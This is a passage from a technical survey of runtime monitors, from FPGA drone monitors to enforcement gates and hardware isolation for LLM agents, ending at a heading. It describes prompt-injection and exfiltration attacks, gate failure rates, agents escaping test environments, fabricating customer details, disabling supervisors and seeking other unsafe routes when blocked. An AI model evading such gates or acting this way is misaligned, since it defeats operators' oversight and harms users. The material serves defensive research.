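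Baumeister and colleagues tested monitors on log files first, then in simulation, on the aircraft's actual hardware and finally in flight, although not every monitor went through all four stages. The specification stayed the same, and only the code connecting it to each environment changed. They used one specification to check that another company's remote-control system switched to its second controller within 200 milliseconds of losing the first. They suggest that a manufacturer could submit such results to an aviation authority as evidence. They don't report that any authority has certified an RTLola monitor, and approval of airborne hardware requires much more than test results.

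More recent work has focused on the language and software monitors. *An Intermediate Program Representation for Optimizing Stream-Based Languages* (Baumeister, Correnson and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster compiler that produces Rust code for small processors. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Kohn, March 2026) extends RTLola's timing checks to rules about an unlimited number of nearby aircraft. The monitor creates a new copy of the stream for each aircraft and deletes it when the aircraft is far enough away.

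They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every specification of this kind, whether the monitor could fail while running. Their checker therefore accepts only specifications it can show are safe, and rejects some harmless ones. The memory required also depends on the amount of traffic, so an FPGA designer would have to set a maximum number of aircraft and decide what the monitor does when that number is exceeded.

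### Checking that the circuit matches the specification

If the compiler has a bug, the chip may enforce a different rule from the one the engineer wrote. One test is to run the specification in RTLola's software interpreter and the circuit on the same recorded data, then compare the alarms. This can find errors but covers only the recorded situations. The hardware compiler also labels each line of VHDL with the part of the specification it implements, which helps an auditor follow the translation. But Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues (2020) point out in *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* that these labels don't prove that the translation is correct.

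They wrote a compiler that does produce such proofs, but it translates Lola specifications into software. It adds annotations to the Rust code it generates, and a separate tool uses them to prove that the monitor never crashes and always computes the right output. For every specification they tried, they either obtained a proof or found an error in the specification. However, Lola lacks RTLola's real-time features. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes Lola as suitable only for high-level properties in which real time and irregularly arriving inputs play no significant role.

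The best recent example comes from Copilot, a framework that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental vehicles. Its rules are also equations over streams, and its compiler turns them into C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tries to prove, for each monitor, that the C code behaves as the specification requires. Checking each monitor's C code is easier than proving the whole compiler correct, and the team built the tool in just under a year.

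The proof is a bisimulation, which means that it matches the state of the specification with the state of the program at every step. Suppose a rule averages the last five temperatures. In the specification, these are the values vₙ to vₙ₊₄ of a stream. The program stores them in an array b with five places, and k marks the oldest. The two states match if

b[(k + i) mod 5] = vₙ₊ᵢ for i = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

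The tool first proves that the specification and the program start in matching states. It then proves that if their states match before a step and both receive the same reading, they raise the same alarms and their states still match afterwards. In this example, the program overwrites the oldest temperature with the new one and advances k by one, so the other four values each become one place older and the new value comes last. By induction, the specification and the program agree for as long as they run. For a thermostat that works this way, the tool split the proof into 44 small logic problems, which a solver handled automatically.

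The tool also found bugs, including one where Copilot's specification language defined the sign of zero as 0 but the generated code returned 1. Drones at NASA's Langley Research Center have flown with monitors that the tool had verified. The monitors warned before dangerous changes of flight mode, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

Scott and colleagues' proof still depends on the Clang compiler and their own tools' models of both languages being correct. For calculations with fractions, they prove only that both versions perform the same operations in the same order. They verify code that Clang compiled without optimisation, so if the drone runs an optimised version, the engineers have to trust Clang to preserve its behaviour.

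The same kind of proof should work for a circuit, with registers in place of the array. Nobody seems to have published one for RTLola's VHDL, which leaves the same gap as in the HILECOP method for Petri nets. Even with a proof of the VHDL, users would still have to trust the synthesis software and the chip.

### How R2U2 and Copilot compare

R2U2, a monitor that researchers at NASA helped to develop, also runs on FPGAs. Its rules use temporal logic with time limits. For example,

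always (land → eventually within 30 s on_ground)

means that whenever the drone receives a command to land, it must be on the ground within 30 seconds. This is shorter than the RTLola equivalent, which needs a stream that starts a timer. But basic temporal logic works with statements that are true or false, so another component would have to compute the average speed first.

| | RTLola | R2U2 | Copilot |
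|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the rules | Equations over streams | Temporal logic with time limits | Equations over streams |
| Where monitors run | FPGA or software | FPGA or software | Software |
| Main guarantee | Memory and timing checked before use | Bounds on memory and time | Proof that the C code matches the specification |
| Use on aircraft | FPGA tested with recorded flights; software in the ground station during VoloDrone flights | External hardware on unmanned aircraft | Drones at NASA Langley |

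For a rule that must run on a separate chip, R2U2 has the stronger record on aircraft. Copilot has the strongest proof, but its monitors are ordinary C programs without the physical separation of an FPGA. None of the three seems to combine an onboard chip, flight experience and a proof that the circuit matches its specification.

### What a correct monitor can miss

A correct translation also preserves mistakes in the specification. The geofence rule that Baumeister and colleagues published in 2020 draws a line from the aircraft's previous position to its current one and checks whether the line crosses a side of the fence. To avoid dividing by zero, it treats a step with almost no change in latitude as a special case, but the published alarm conditions for that case can never all be true. An aircraft that crosses the fence while flying due east or west would seem to escape detection. The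 12 crossings in the replay didn't reveal this, and neither would a proof about the circuit.

The monitor can also only check what its inputs contain. If the GPS position is wrong by 30 metres, the drone can be outside the fence while the monitor correctly computes from that position that it is inside. Comparing sensors helps, but not if they share the same error. A designer may also be unable to send the monitor all the data. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (2026) reports that the connection between a processor and an FPGA has limited capacity even when both are on the same chip. A designer can reduce the load by having the monitor check only the traffic on the bus that links the processor to other components. For a drone that a language model controls, the monitor can check the commands and the flight, but not whether the model interpreted the request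 correctly.

A monitor can't settle some requirements during a flight. For example, if a drone may leave its area briefly but must always eventually return, no finite record can prove that it has kept or broken the rule. As with other liveness properties, the engineer has to add a deadline so that the monitor can detect violations.

Even a detectable violation may come to light too late. Suppose the drone in the example has been flying at 8 metres per second and suddenly speeds up to 20. After t seconds, its ten-second average is

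(8 × (10 − t) + 20t) / 10 = 8 + 1.2t,

which passes the limit of 12 after 3.3 seconds. The monitor checks once a second, so the alarm comes between 3.3 and 4.3 seconds after the change, when the drone has already flown 67 to 87 metres at the higher speed. The few microseconds that the circuit needs make no practical difference. A shorter window would detect the change sooner but would also raise more alarms about harmless gusts.

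The geofence trigger has a similar problem, because it raises an alarm only once the drone is outside. A drone flying at 12 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² travels another 24 metres before it stops. The engineer could set the monitored fence at least that far inside the real one, or predict the crossing, as the VoloDrone specification does by estimating the time left before the aircraft reaches the fence. The warning helps only if the pilot or a backup controller can stop the aircraft within that time.

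## Which rules can a gate enforce on a software agent, and at what cost?

A gate can enforce a rule exactly if it can work out, from the actions so far and the one now proposed, whether that action would break the rule. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of an assistant that sends email and transfers money for a user under three rules:

- It must never email personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list.
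- It must never transfer more than a set amount to the same recipient in one day.
- It must send nothing after the user revokes its access.

The daily cap needs only arithmetic. The gate keeps a total for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer of v dollars only if

spent + v ≤ cap.

Suppose the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent Bob $300 today. The gate blocks a transfer of $250, which would bring the total to $550, but allows one of $200. To enforce the revocation, the gate needs only one bit of memory, which changes when the user withdraws access. If every action passes through the gate and its clock is trustworthy, it blocks every violation of these two rules and nothing else.

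The rule about personal data is harder to enforce because, while the gate can easily look up a recipient on the list, no formula picks out the emails that contain personal data. "The man in room 12 went home on Tuesday" might identify a patient to some readers but not others. The gate has to rely on a judge, usually a language model or a smaller classifier, which will sometimes be wrong, just as a false token can pass every check on a coordination chip.

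### What a gate can enforce exactly

In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. Five years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described edit automata, which can enforce more because they can also hold actions back and release them later. Ray extends this theory to agents, whose actions are often irreversible and can involve any recipient or amount.

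Ray's gate must be sound, meaning that the actions that take effect never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning that it changes nothing if all the agent's proposals comply. A gate that blocks everything is sound but not transparent.

Let P be the set of infinite sequences of actions that obey the rule, and let Good(P) be the set of finite sequences that don't yet contain a violation. After a history u, the gate allows a proposed action a only if

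ua is in Good(P).

Ray proves that if at least one sequence obeys the rule, a sound and transparent gate exists exactly when P is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise Good(P). In Ray's model, the memory consists of a finite set of states, a fixed number of registers, and counters, including one for each recipient. The gate can also run fixed yes-or-no checks, such as whether a recipient is on the list, and the theorem assumes the results are correct.

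For the first half of the proof, the gate is sound because it never lets the history leave Good(P), and transparent because a compliant sequence never leaves Good(P). For the second half, suppose P isn't a safety property. Then some infinite sequence breaks the rule even though every finite prefix of it could still continue into a compliant sequence. The gate has to allow each step, because blocking it might interfere with a compliant sequence, so it allows the whole violation.

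"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is a rule of this kind. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, it can't take the money back when no confirmation comes, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that the assistant would have confirmed. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both, but this fails if the assistant needs the receipt before it can confirm. A deadline would let a monitor detect a missing confirmation, but a gate couldn't make anyone confirm in time.

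Often the practical solution is to reverse the order of the steps. The rule "no payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it exactly.

The theorem assumes that a blocked action has no effect. That assumption is reasonable for an unsent email, but not for a vehicle that has no safe way to stop.

### When the rule depends on meaning

A judge usually scores each proposed action, and the gate blocks the action if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more compliant actions. Let β be the share of violations that the gate misses and α the share of compliant actions that it blocks. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that for any permitted β, the information available to the judge determines a minimum α, which no wrapper or combination of judges using the same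 information can lower.

Most of the actions a gate blocks can be harmless even when its judge is fairly good, because violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 emails break the rule, and the gate misses 5% of violations and blocks 10% of compliant emails. It then blocks 9 or 10 emails that break the rule and 99 that comply.

Misses also accumulate. If an agent attempts H violations and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

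R = 1 − (1 − β)^H.

If a judge misses 5% of violations and an agent attempts ten, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%, assuming the misses are independent. To keep that chance at 5%, the judge could miss only about one violation in 200.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the content an agent reads. Ray set a maximum miss rate and used part of the data to choose a threshold that would meet it. For a judge based on Gemma-2-9B, the threshold chosen for a 10% limit missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of harmless instructions. With a 5% limit, the method blocked every instruction, whichever judge it used.

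The result for the 5% limit mostly reflects how little data there was. There were only 35 violations, and half of them, 17 or 18, were used to choose the threshold. With so few examples, this method can't certify a miss rate below about 5.3%, even for a judge that catches every violation. The judges also saw only the instructions, without the surrounding conversation that would have helped them. Manipulated inputs make judges even less reliable, so error rates measured on ordinary data don't apply during an attack.

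### What the agent does after a block

Error rates measured on a fixed set of examples leave out how the agent responds to being blocked. Ray describes two systems with the same judge and the same behaviour when no gate is present. After a block, the agent in one system stops, while the agent in the other proposes a new violation. No amount of data from ungated runs would be enough to distinguish the two, so finding out how a gate will perform requires running the agent with the gate in place.

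Ray did this with a 7-billion-parameter agent, in 949 runs for each condition:

| | No gate | Gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge | Gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Share of calls blocked | – | 78% | 12% |
| User's task completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. Blocking 78% of calls at random would also have prevented many attacks, though it would probably have disrupted users' tasks more. The larger judge interfered much less, but its effect on attacks wasn't statistically significant.

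Some attacks succeeded only because of the gate. A separate comparison covered 389 tasks. With the smaller judge, the attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 tasks and only with it in 5. With the larger judge, these numbers were 29 and 22, so the new successful attacks nearly cancelled out those the gate prevented.

### Which rules a program can check in advance

An organisation with hundreds of rules needs to know whether each one can ever block anything, since a mistake might make a rule's conditions impossible to satisfy. Ray shows that the rule language determines whether a program can detect such a mistake.

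If the rule language has two counters that rules can increase, decrease and test for zero, no program can correctly decide, for every set of rules, whether a given rule ever takes effect. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so deciding this would mean deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no program can do in general.

The problem becomes solvable if counters only go up and each rule compares a counter with a fixed number, never with another counter. The daily cap meets both conditions. Once Bob's total exceeds $500, the exact amount no longer matters, so for whole-dollar transfers the checker needs only 502 values (0 to 500 and "over"). It also needs to consider only one recipient, because the rule treats all recipients alike. The check is in PSPACE, a class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly not in a reasonable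 time.

A gate can still enforce rules outside this class, because it only has to evaluate one action at a time. But an automatic check then can't reliably find rules that never take effect.

### Tracking where data came from

A gate can avoid judging meaning by tracking where data came from. For example, it can check whether any of an email's content came from the customer database, rather than whether the email contains personal data.

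CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses this approach to resist hidden instructions. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL treats the language model as a black box, expresses the plan in a restricted form of Python, and checks each tool call against the origin and context of its data. A check on data origin can stop an agent from putting confidential data in a plausible email, which an ordinary sandbox that permits email can't do. The design's weakness is that Python makes it hard to analyse a plan in advance or give strong guarantees about where its data will go, because variables can change type, errors can redirect a program, and programs can inspect and alter themselves.

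*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that type commands into a terminal. In its example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside website, overwrites the report with a confidential list of servers, and runs the same upload command again. A gate that checks only the command can't distinguish the two uploads.

Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and holds back network traffic until the rules have approved it. From these records it infers simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". Every file f has a label σ(f), such as Public or Sensitive, and the agent's memory has a label T. In slightly simplified form, with max meaning the stricter label, the rules are:

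- After the agent reads f, T becomes max(T, σ(f)).
- After a copy from f to g, σ(g) becomes σ(f).
- The agent may upload f only if max(T, σ(f)) is Public.

The copy changes the report's label to Sensitive, so Tether blocks the repeated upload. Passing the list through several temporary files wouldn't avoid the block, because the label follows each copy.

The rules are written in Lean 4, a programming language that also supports machine-checked proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved that adding more permissive rules cannot override a denial, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, and that a blocked action leaves the labels unchanged. Someone writing a policy can also prove properties of that policy, such as that an agent never gains access to a secret, however long the sequence of actions.

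These proofs start from the inferred actions. If Tether fails to notice that a program copied a file, the label is wrong and the proof doesn't help. Sistla and colleagues tested this step by generating many different ways to move data and comparing the results with the right answers, but they didn't prove it correct. Where the evidence is unclear, Tether assumes the worst. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the new file as containing the old one's data. The agent's own label also never goes down, so an assistant that has read one confidential file can't upload anything afterwards, except to approved sites. (Rules for lowering labels are possible, but the benchmark policy didn't need them.)

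In tests on two collections of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack in scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks through systems that Tether doesn't trace, such as databases, although Tether can block all contact with them. The scope also excludes attacks that depend purely on meaning. For example, an agent that deliberately put a bug in the code it was asked to write probably wouldn't break any rule about data flow.

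### Writing rules about actions and their order

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a simpler language. A rule names an event, a condition and a response:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

A rule can require the assistant to ask the user before any transfer to someone outside the family. It can instead make the assistant stop, take a different action, or have the language model reconsider. The rules are easy to read, but their conditions can be any function a programmer supplies. Checking whether a recipient is on a list of relatives is exact, whereas checking *contains_sensitive_info* requires a fallible judgment.

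Wang and colleagues report that their rules prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents, all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, and all traffic violations in the driving scenarios they tested. The checks took milliseconds.

Rules about order need a memory of earlier actions. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used first-order temporal logic, which can refer to particular objects as well as to time. One of their rules is

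always, for every a: destructive(a) → once in the past, approved(a).

One rule requires earlier approval for every deletion or similar action. A monitor that checked five such rules against recorded runs from existing benchmarks flagged 71.8% of 483 multi-step attacks in one collection and 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks in AgentDojo. It also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless runs.

The monitor worked correctly, since independent programs flagged the same 347 of the 483 attacks. But the records it checked rarely included approvals, so the rule requiring approval for deletions flagged nearly every deletion, and a list of risky words would have done equally well. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where harmless runs also transfer money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that this kind of logic adds something only when the agent's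 software keeps a trustworthy history. Their results come from replayed runs, so they don't show how an agent would respond to being blocked.

### Checking the plan before the first action

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, combine a gate with a plan that a program verifies in advance. One of their rules for an airline agent says that before each cancellation c there must be a check c′ such that

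c′ comes before c, c′ and c concern the same reservation, and c′ found that no flight has been flown.

In Soteria, the language model writes a plan with branches, for example "look up the reservation; if the customer booked within 24 hours, cancel it; otherwise refuse". A verifier called Dafny checks that the plan can't get stuck, that every tool receives valid inputs, and that every path obeys the rules. The example plan fails because it doesn't check whether any of the flights have already been flown, so the model has to repair it before the agent acts. If the model runs out of attempts, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan. Because the agent may depart from the plan, a gate also checks each tool call against the same rules. When the gate blocks a call, the agent can return to the remaining steps of the plan.

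Planning ahead also helps with duties that a gate can't enforce, such as a rule that the agent must read each file back after writing it. The verifier can reject any plan in which a path ends without that step, and Soteria checks again for unmet duties when the agent finishes.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. On average, its success rate was 1.7 times that of the best competing method, with no violations. However, they counted violations of the same formulas that the gate enforces, so a correctly built gate must score zero. They also corrected and added formulas while auditing the results.

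Task success is a more informative comparison, although a run counted as a success only if it had no violations. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec and Soteria both completed 60% of tasks, but some of AgentSpec's runs broke a rule, which left it with 50%. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88%, while no other method completed more than 70% even when runs with violations were included. In a third set of tasks, which involved files and documents, Soteria reduced the share that Opus completed from 30.2% to 18.6%, though without a gate Opus completed only 11.6% without a violation.

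| | Rules describe | Guarantee | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | An event, a condition and a response | The response follows whenever the condition is true | Conditions may rely on a fallible judge |
| CaMeL | Permitted uses of data, by origin | Checks on every tool call | Plans in Python are hard to analyse |
| Tether | Labels on files and on the agent's memory | Proofs about the policy for sequences of any length | The inferred actions must be right |
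| Temporal logic monitor | Order and timing of actions | Exact detection on a recorded run | Records often lack approvals and times |
| Soteria | Order of calls and flow of values between them | No call that breaks a formula | The formulas and tool descriptions must be right |

### Does enforcement make agents less useful?

Soteria's results seem to conflict with a finding known as the verifier tax. In one experiment, a verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, attributes this to blocked agents finding other unsafe routes. The review calls the verifier tax the most significant result in research on enforcement, but gives it the lowest certainty rating because it rests on a single study.

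That study is by Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. They tested two fairly small models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Their figures don't show that the verifier reduced safe success:

| | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, with verifier | All successes, no verifier | All successes, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
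| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

The agents almost never succeeded safely in the first place. The clear drawback was extra computation, since the agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

The verifier was a language model with the same weights as the agent it checked. After three rejections in a row, the agent's last proposal went ahead anyway, though this was rare. Many violations involved invented customer details. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to identify themselves, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it. Sah and colleagues suggest a deterministic gate that accepts only identifiers that have already appeared in the session. This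 would be an exact rule about history, of the kind Ray's theorem covers.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested deterministic gates on the airline tasks of τ-bench's successor. Each gate was a short program that compared a proposed change with the database, for example to check whether the airline's rules allowed a cancellation. With four gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

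The gates helped because the airline's tools carried out any properly formatted request, even a forbidden one. Without gates, 78% of failures left the wrong data in the system and produced no error message. When a gate refused a request, the agent received a reason and could try something else. In tasks where the right outcome is to leave a booking unchanged, blocking the change may be most of what the agent needs to succeed.

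The cancellation gate accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and all 161 of its blocks were correct. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. In the shop, where the tools already enforced their own rules, the gates added little. The newer GPT-5.2 model also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test.

These experiments suggest that enforcement's effect on task success depends mainly on how often the gate blocks harmless actions and on whether the agent can recover. Ray's stricter judge blocked most calls and reduced task success, whereas an accurate gate that explained its refusals increased it. Agent-C, a system described in Dantas and colleagues' survey, goes further by making the model generate a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. With it, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 66.1%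 to 70.6%.

### Who writes the rules?

All of these gates need someone to turn a written policy into precise rules. For Soteria, a language model drafted the rules as formulas, and people then compared them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. A bank or hospital would have far more policies, and they would keep changing.

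Language models can write many rules unaided, but the rules miss some cases. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules for household robots. When these rules flagged an action, they were right 95.56% of the time, but they caught only 70.96% of the hazards. The model's rules for driving prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automate more of the process. A language model translates the policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. A conventional program then checks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never take effect, and another language model judges whether the code matches the original policy. The first model then tries again, using the feedback from both checks.

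Mondl and colleagues applied this to an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. Earlier researchers had written code by hand for 23 of the rules. When Mondl and colleagues replayed 300 runs that already complied with those 23, the new code blocked 167 of them, which they present as evidence of wider coverage. But the code blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, and these were ordinary tasks rather than attacks. If a hospital installed these rules unchanged, its agent could hardly ever update a record.

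The same problem that Kekatos and colleagues found is probably part of the explanation. Two of the rules that blocked the most actions required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before each change, and the recorded agents had been working without those rules. An agent that received the refusals might learn to ask for confirmation. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage rather than usefulness, so their test doesn't show whether it would. They warn that overly strict rules lead developers to switch the protection off.

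Cedar also keeps no record of earlier calls. It could check whether a recipient is on the approved list, but it could enforce the daily cap only if another program kept the totals and supplied them with each request.

The hardest errors to find are valid rules that don't match what the policy's author meant. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The syntax was correct in 96.1% of cases, but the meaning was correct in only 24.8%, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do much better. But a program that checks syntax and contradictions can't find these errors, because it has no access to the author's intent.

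Even the daily cap can be read in two ways. If "one day" means a calendar day, the assistant can send Bob $500 at 11:55 p.m. and another $500 ten minutes later. If it means any 24-hour period, the gate should block the second transfer. The gate can easily enforce either version exactly, so someone who knows the purpose of the cap has to choose between them.

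## What does separate hardware add to the limits on a software agent?

A daily cap on transfers is useless if the assistant can switch off the program that checks it. Separate hardware puts that program on a processor that the assistant's code can't normally reach. The Guarded Swarms simulation showed the need for this separation, because a sabotaged program in it could ignore its own veto.

If the gate is code inside the agent's own program, anything that can change the program can remove the gate. NVIDIA describes an agent with full access and only internal guardrails as "a long-running process policing itself". A gate in a separate process is safer, but both processes depend on the same operating system, so one bug there can defeat the gate. Kinds of isolation can be compared by what each leaves in the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly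 for the guarantee to hold.

### Five ways to isolate an agent

A process sandbox relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. On Linux, Landlock can confine an agent to certain folders, and seccomp can block some of its requests to the kernel. A container also gives the agent its own view of the files and network, but it shares the host's kernel. Linux has around 40 million lines of code, and although any one computer runs only part of it, nobody has proved that part correct. The software that sets up containers can also have flaws. In 2025, Wiz Research disclosed a critical flaw in NVIDIA's container software that allowed programs to escape the container (Kerravala, 2026, *Nvidia built the AI factory*).

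A virtual machine gives the agent a complete simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine. Most hypervisors have no proof of correctness, including the ordinary version of KVM, the hypervisor in Linux. However, researchers at Columbia University restructured KVM around a core of a few thousand lines and proved that this core protects each virtual machine's data.

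seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system kernel that leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. It has about 10,000 lines of code. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires, and later proofs showed that the specification enforces access rights. Programs on seL4 hold these rights as capabilities, which are tokens they can't forge. A designer could put the agent and a copy of Linux in one compartment, and give the only capability for the network card to a small gate program in another. Even if the agent took over Linux, it could send data over the network only through the gate. The proofs assume that the processor and start-up code work correctly, and they don't cover information leaks through timing or the gate's own code.

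CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, builds capabilities into the processor. In most programs, a pointer is just a memory address. In CHERI it also carries bounds, permissions and a hidden tag that marks it as genuine. The processor allows a read at address a only if

tag = 1, base ≤ a < top, and the permissions include reading.

A program can narrow a capability but never widen it. Suppose an attacker uses a malicious picture to take control of an agent's image library. If the library has capabilities only for the picture and the output, it can't read a password stored elsewhere in the same program. In 2022, researchers proved this kind of confinement for the instruction set of Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor. The proof covers the specification, not the physical chip, and the software that hands out the first capabilities still has to be correct.

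The last option is a separate processor. A data processing unit (DPU) is a programmable processor that handles a server's network and storage traffic. It runs its own operating system, so a bug in the server's kernel doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the DPU. But this separation doesn't guarantee that the programs on the DPU are correct.

| | What it isolates | What researchers have proved | What users must still trust |
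|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | A process from files and other processes | Nothing for Linux as a whole | The kernel and the sandbox software |
| Virtual machine | A guest system from the host | Usually nothing, but a modified KVM has a proof | The hypervisor and, for ordinary KVM, the host's kernel |
| seL4 | Programs from one another | The C code matches a specification that enforces access rights | The hardware, start-up code and setup of access rights |
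| CHERI | Parts of a program from one another | Code can't widen its own access, for Morello's instruction set | The chip and the software that hands out capabilities |
| DPU | The gate from the server's software | Apparently nothing for current products | The DPU's operating system, firmware, programs and management tools |

### NVIDIA's two gates

NVIDIA (2026) announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September, citing reports from several AI companies that agents had broken out of test environments. In July 2026, for example, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident in August (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

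The platform has two main parts. OpenShell is open-source software that runs the agent in a sandbox on the server's main processor. Sentry is a second layer of monitoring and enforcement that runs on a BlueField-4 DPU. In the design NVIDIA (2026) describes, the DPU sits on the server's only path to the model. Sentry is optional, according to *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026).

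OpenShell has four components. The sandbox confines the agent, and the supervisor is the gate that checks the agent's outgoing requests. The gateway manages many sandboxes and their policies, and the policy prover analyses what a policy permits.

NVIDIA's descriptions of the supervisor differ. In an October post, NVIDIA (2026) writes that the supervisor runs "completely separate to the sandbox". NVIDIA's OpenShell manual places it inside each sandbox's workload, where it starts the agent as a restricted child process. If the manual is right, the supervisor and the agent are separate processes that depend on the same kernel, so an agent that took over the kernel could disable the supervisor. A gate on another processor would help most in that situation.

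### Following one tool call

Suppose an agent fixing a software bug needs to read report 42 in the company's bug tracker. The policy lets it read reports but not write to the tracker.

1. The agent's program sends the conversation to the model through the supervisor and the BlueField-4. The model's reply, "read report 42", returns the same way, so Sentry can inspect the proposal before the agent acts on it.
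2. The agent starts a tool to make the call. The sandbox limits which files the tool can open and what it can ask the kernel to do.
3. The supervisor checks where the request is going, which program sent it and whether it would read or write. It allows this one.
4. The supervisor replaces a placeholder with the real password for the tracker. The agent never has the password, so it can't leak it.
5. The request passes through DOCA Tower, Sentry's inspection program on the DPU. According to an AI-generated summary that NVIDIA publishes with its post, Tower decrypts the traffic and compares each request with its own rules.
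6. The report comes back, and the agent includes it in its next message to the model, which again passes through the DPU.

Now suppose report 42 contains hidden instructions, and the model proposes posting the company's source code as a comment. The supervisor blocks the request in step 3 because it would write to the tracker. If the agent has disabled the supervisor, the request must still pass through Tower, which can block it if an administrator has given Tower the same rule.

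Sentry can also quarantine the agent. Cutting it off from the model is effective because the agent needs the model to choose each new step. But a script the agent has already started doesn't need the model and could keep running on the server. Quarantine also can't undo a request that has already gone through.

A tool call that deletes a file in the agent's own folder creates no network traffic, so Tower has nothing to block. Sentry also examines the server's memory for signs of threats or misbehaviour, which might reveal the deletion. But only the sandbox can prevent the deletion, and it won't if the agent has permission to change files in that folder.

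### What NVIDIA means by formal policy verification

The policy prover checks whether a policy grants more than an organisation's maximum. Let C(x) mean that a proposed policy allows action x, and M(x) that the maximum allows it. An action includes details such as the program, the destination, the type of request and the web address. The prover looks for an x such that

C(x) and not M(x).

If no such action exists, everything the policy allows is within the maximum. Suppose the maximum lets agents read the bug tracker but not write to it, and a developer proposes a policy that lets one program make any request to addresses that begin with "/reports/". The prover could return a write request to "/reports/42/comments" as a counterexample. It treats the rules as logical formulas, so it doesn't need to try every address.

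NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page limits the claim to "modeled permissions". A successful check proves only properties of the policy, so it doesn't show that the supervisor enforces the policy correctly or that the kernel has no bugs. The result is therefore much narrower than the seL4 proof, which covers the program that does the enforcing.

The maximum can also be wrong, or fail to cover the way an attack happens. CNCF's *Formal Verification for Policy Configurations* gives the example of someone who verifies a policy that restricts access to stored data, then publishes the access token. Anyone can then use the token, even though the policy works as intended.

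The check is most useful when permissions change. When OpenShell blocks an agent, the agent can propose a new policy for a person to approve. The prover can show the reviewer which new permissions go beyond the maximum, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's explanation. If the reviewer approves a bad policy anyway, a gate on separate hardware doesn't help.

### Which claims has anyone tested?

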